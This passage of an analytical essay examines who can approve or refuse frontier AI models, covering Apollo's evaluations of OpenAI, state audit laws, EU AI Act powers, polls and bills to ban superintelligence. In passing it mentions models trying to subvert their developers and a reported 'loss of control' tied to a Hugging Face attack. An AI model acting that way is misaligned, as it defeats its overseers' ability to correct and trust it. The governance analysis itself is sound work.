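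A layperson can understand all four and see that the second and third are less reassuring if the fourth is false. Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can remove confidential information but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

The terms are tighter for what Apollo learns from talking to staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI replied that no standards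 for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Von Arx is right that conversations matter, because people inside a company often know which test nobody wanted to run. Still, Apollo's reports could give a board or a regulator much better evidence than it has now. The reports would not be approvals. Apollo can publicly report any finding that models have tried to subvert their developers, but OpenAI will decide what happens next.

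### Regulators

No American regulator has to approve a frontier model before its release. The federal government does deal with the companies, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting at the White House about frontier-model rules that the public cannot read. Secret rules are hard to reconcile with Lazar's publicity requirement. Some secrecy about weapons tests is reasonable, but there is little need to conceal who decides and by what procedure.

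California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Illinois law adds outside audits. An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules, but a clean audit does not amount to permission to release a model. States can also sue. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at the company. A lawsuit comes after the harm, though it might change what the company does next.

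The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which require the makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice send the Commission a report on each of their most capable models around the time of release.

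None of this requires the Commission to approve a model before release, so a company may start selling one while officials are still reading about it. The law also applies less fully before a model is on sale, when a successor might already be doing research and designing the next one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the European and Californian rules, applies to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. An approval system that began at release would have come too late for Ash, which started work in a closed data centre.

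In September, OpenAI called for international technical standards on frontier AI, including shared measures of how far models are improving themselves. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company does not intend them as a system for licensing, mandatory checks before release or model approval. Governments would decide whether to put them into law. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI does ask for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release. These evaluations would give officials information about a model, but officials would still need the power to refuse approval.

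The arrangements look like this in early December 2026:

| Who | What they decide | What they see, and who produces it | Can they refuse? | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether the risk assessment is adequate and plans can proceed | A Risk Report by staff, with colleagues' criticism | Yes | No rejected report is public |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Nothing on an ordinary report; both must approve one that relies heavily on marginal risk | The same report and criticism | Yes, when their approval is required | None public |
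| OpenAI's leadership | Whether to accept its advisory group's recommendations | Recommendations by senior staff | Yes | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but who decided is unclear |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees leadership's decisions | Information from the company | Yes, it can halt a release | None public |
| Board committees under the Accord | Oversee audits and repairs | Reports by internal and outside auditors | The Accord does not say | Too early to tell |
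| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Nothing; they inspect and publish | Selected models, data and staff, plus their own tests | No | Not applicable |
| Auditors under state law | Nothing; they audit | The company's records and practices | No | Not applicable |
| European Commission | Whether a company has broken the AI Act | Company documents and its own tests | It can seek a restriction or withdrawal, usually after release | None known |
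| The public | Nothing directly | Published reports, often with redactions | No | Not applicable |

### Polls and prohibition bills

According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wrote in September that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". The public can express views in opinion polls, but no country is known to have held a binding vote on the question, and assemblies of the kind Landemore proposes have no power over any company's models.

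In a spring 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of people chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The alternative, developing AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer such rules, got 9%. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the question combined data security with AI safety, so someone worried only about a stolen bank password would have had good reason to join the 80%. The poll also came before the Hugging Face attack, so current opinion may well be different.

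The Future of Life Institute's poll was more relevant because it covered superintelligence and made scientific agreement a condition. Neither poll included a question about who should decide, or whether a particular company should build a particular model. Even a perfect poll would only measure what people want. Respondents did not hear evidence from both sides, and no company had agreed to act on the results.

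Legislators could turn such opinions into a decision. Common Dreams reports that the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would prohibit superintelligent systems and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. Sanders has since urged what he calls "the new Democratic majority" to act. President Trump could veto the bill if it passed.

On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for the bill, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties have asked the prime minister to adopt it. His role makes him a better source on what the bill's supporters want than on its chances of passing. A bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law unless the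 government makes time for it.

If either bill passed, elected representatives would be refusing a whole class of AI systems in advance. They would not need to understand the design of any future system, because their reason would be that nobody can yet show such systems to be safe. Someone would still have to decide when a model counts as superintelligent. A company would have an incentive to say that its latest model fell just short, and an AI adviser might be the best judge of whether that was true.

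### The four conditions in practice

An approval means something only if the people giving it can refuse, their answer depends on the facts, they can change the question, and responsibility falls on those who hold the power. Anthropic's board can meet the first condition only when someone asks for its approval, and nobody does so for an ordinary Risk Report. If the board only hears about a decision afterwards, it has not ratified that decision, and Anthropic could not fairly say that the board had approved the model.

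When a report relies heavily on marginal risk, the directors can formally refuse to approve it, but the report may cover models that customers already use, so refusing could mean withdrawing a product that brings in much of the company's revenue. Outsiders cannot tell whether the directors' answer depends on the facts, because no such vote is public. The directors have some power over the question, because they approve changes to the policy itself and could insist on hearing from an outside reviewer first. Responsibility is the weakest point. The directors answer to the Trust and to shareholders, and the company's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, but people who never dealt with the company have no comparable way to hold any of them to account.

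The European Commission does better on all four, at least once a model is on sale. It can run its own tests, demand changes or seek a withdrawal, so it is not limited to a simple yes or no. Companies can challenge its fines in court, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission. It would need enough specialists to use these powers, as the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests. But the Commission does not approve models, so a company would be wrong to cite its silence as approval. The Commission may be satisfied, or it may not have finished its review.

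The public does not meet the first condition, because nobody has asked it for approval that it could refuse. People can refuse to buy a model, but the company may still use it to design the next one. They can vote for candidates who support a ban, but a voter who also cares about taxes and hospitals may find no candidate who agrees with her on all three. Americans and Britons at least have legislatures that could regulate companies within their borders, but the farmer in Peru has no vote in either country, and none of the procedures above requires anyone to ask her.
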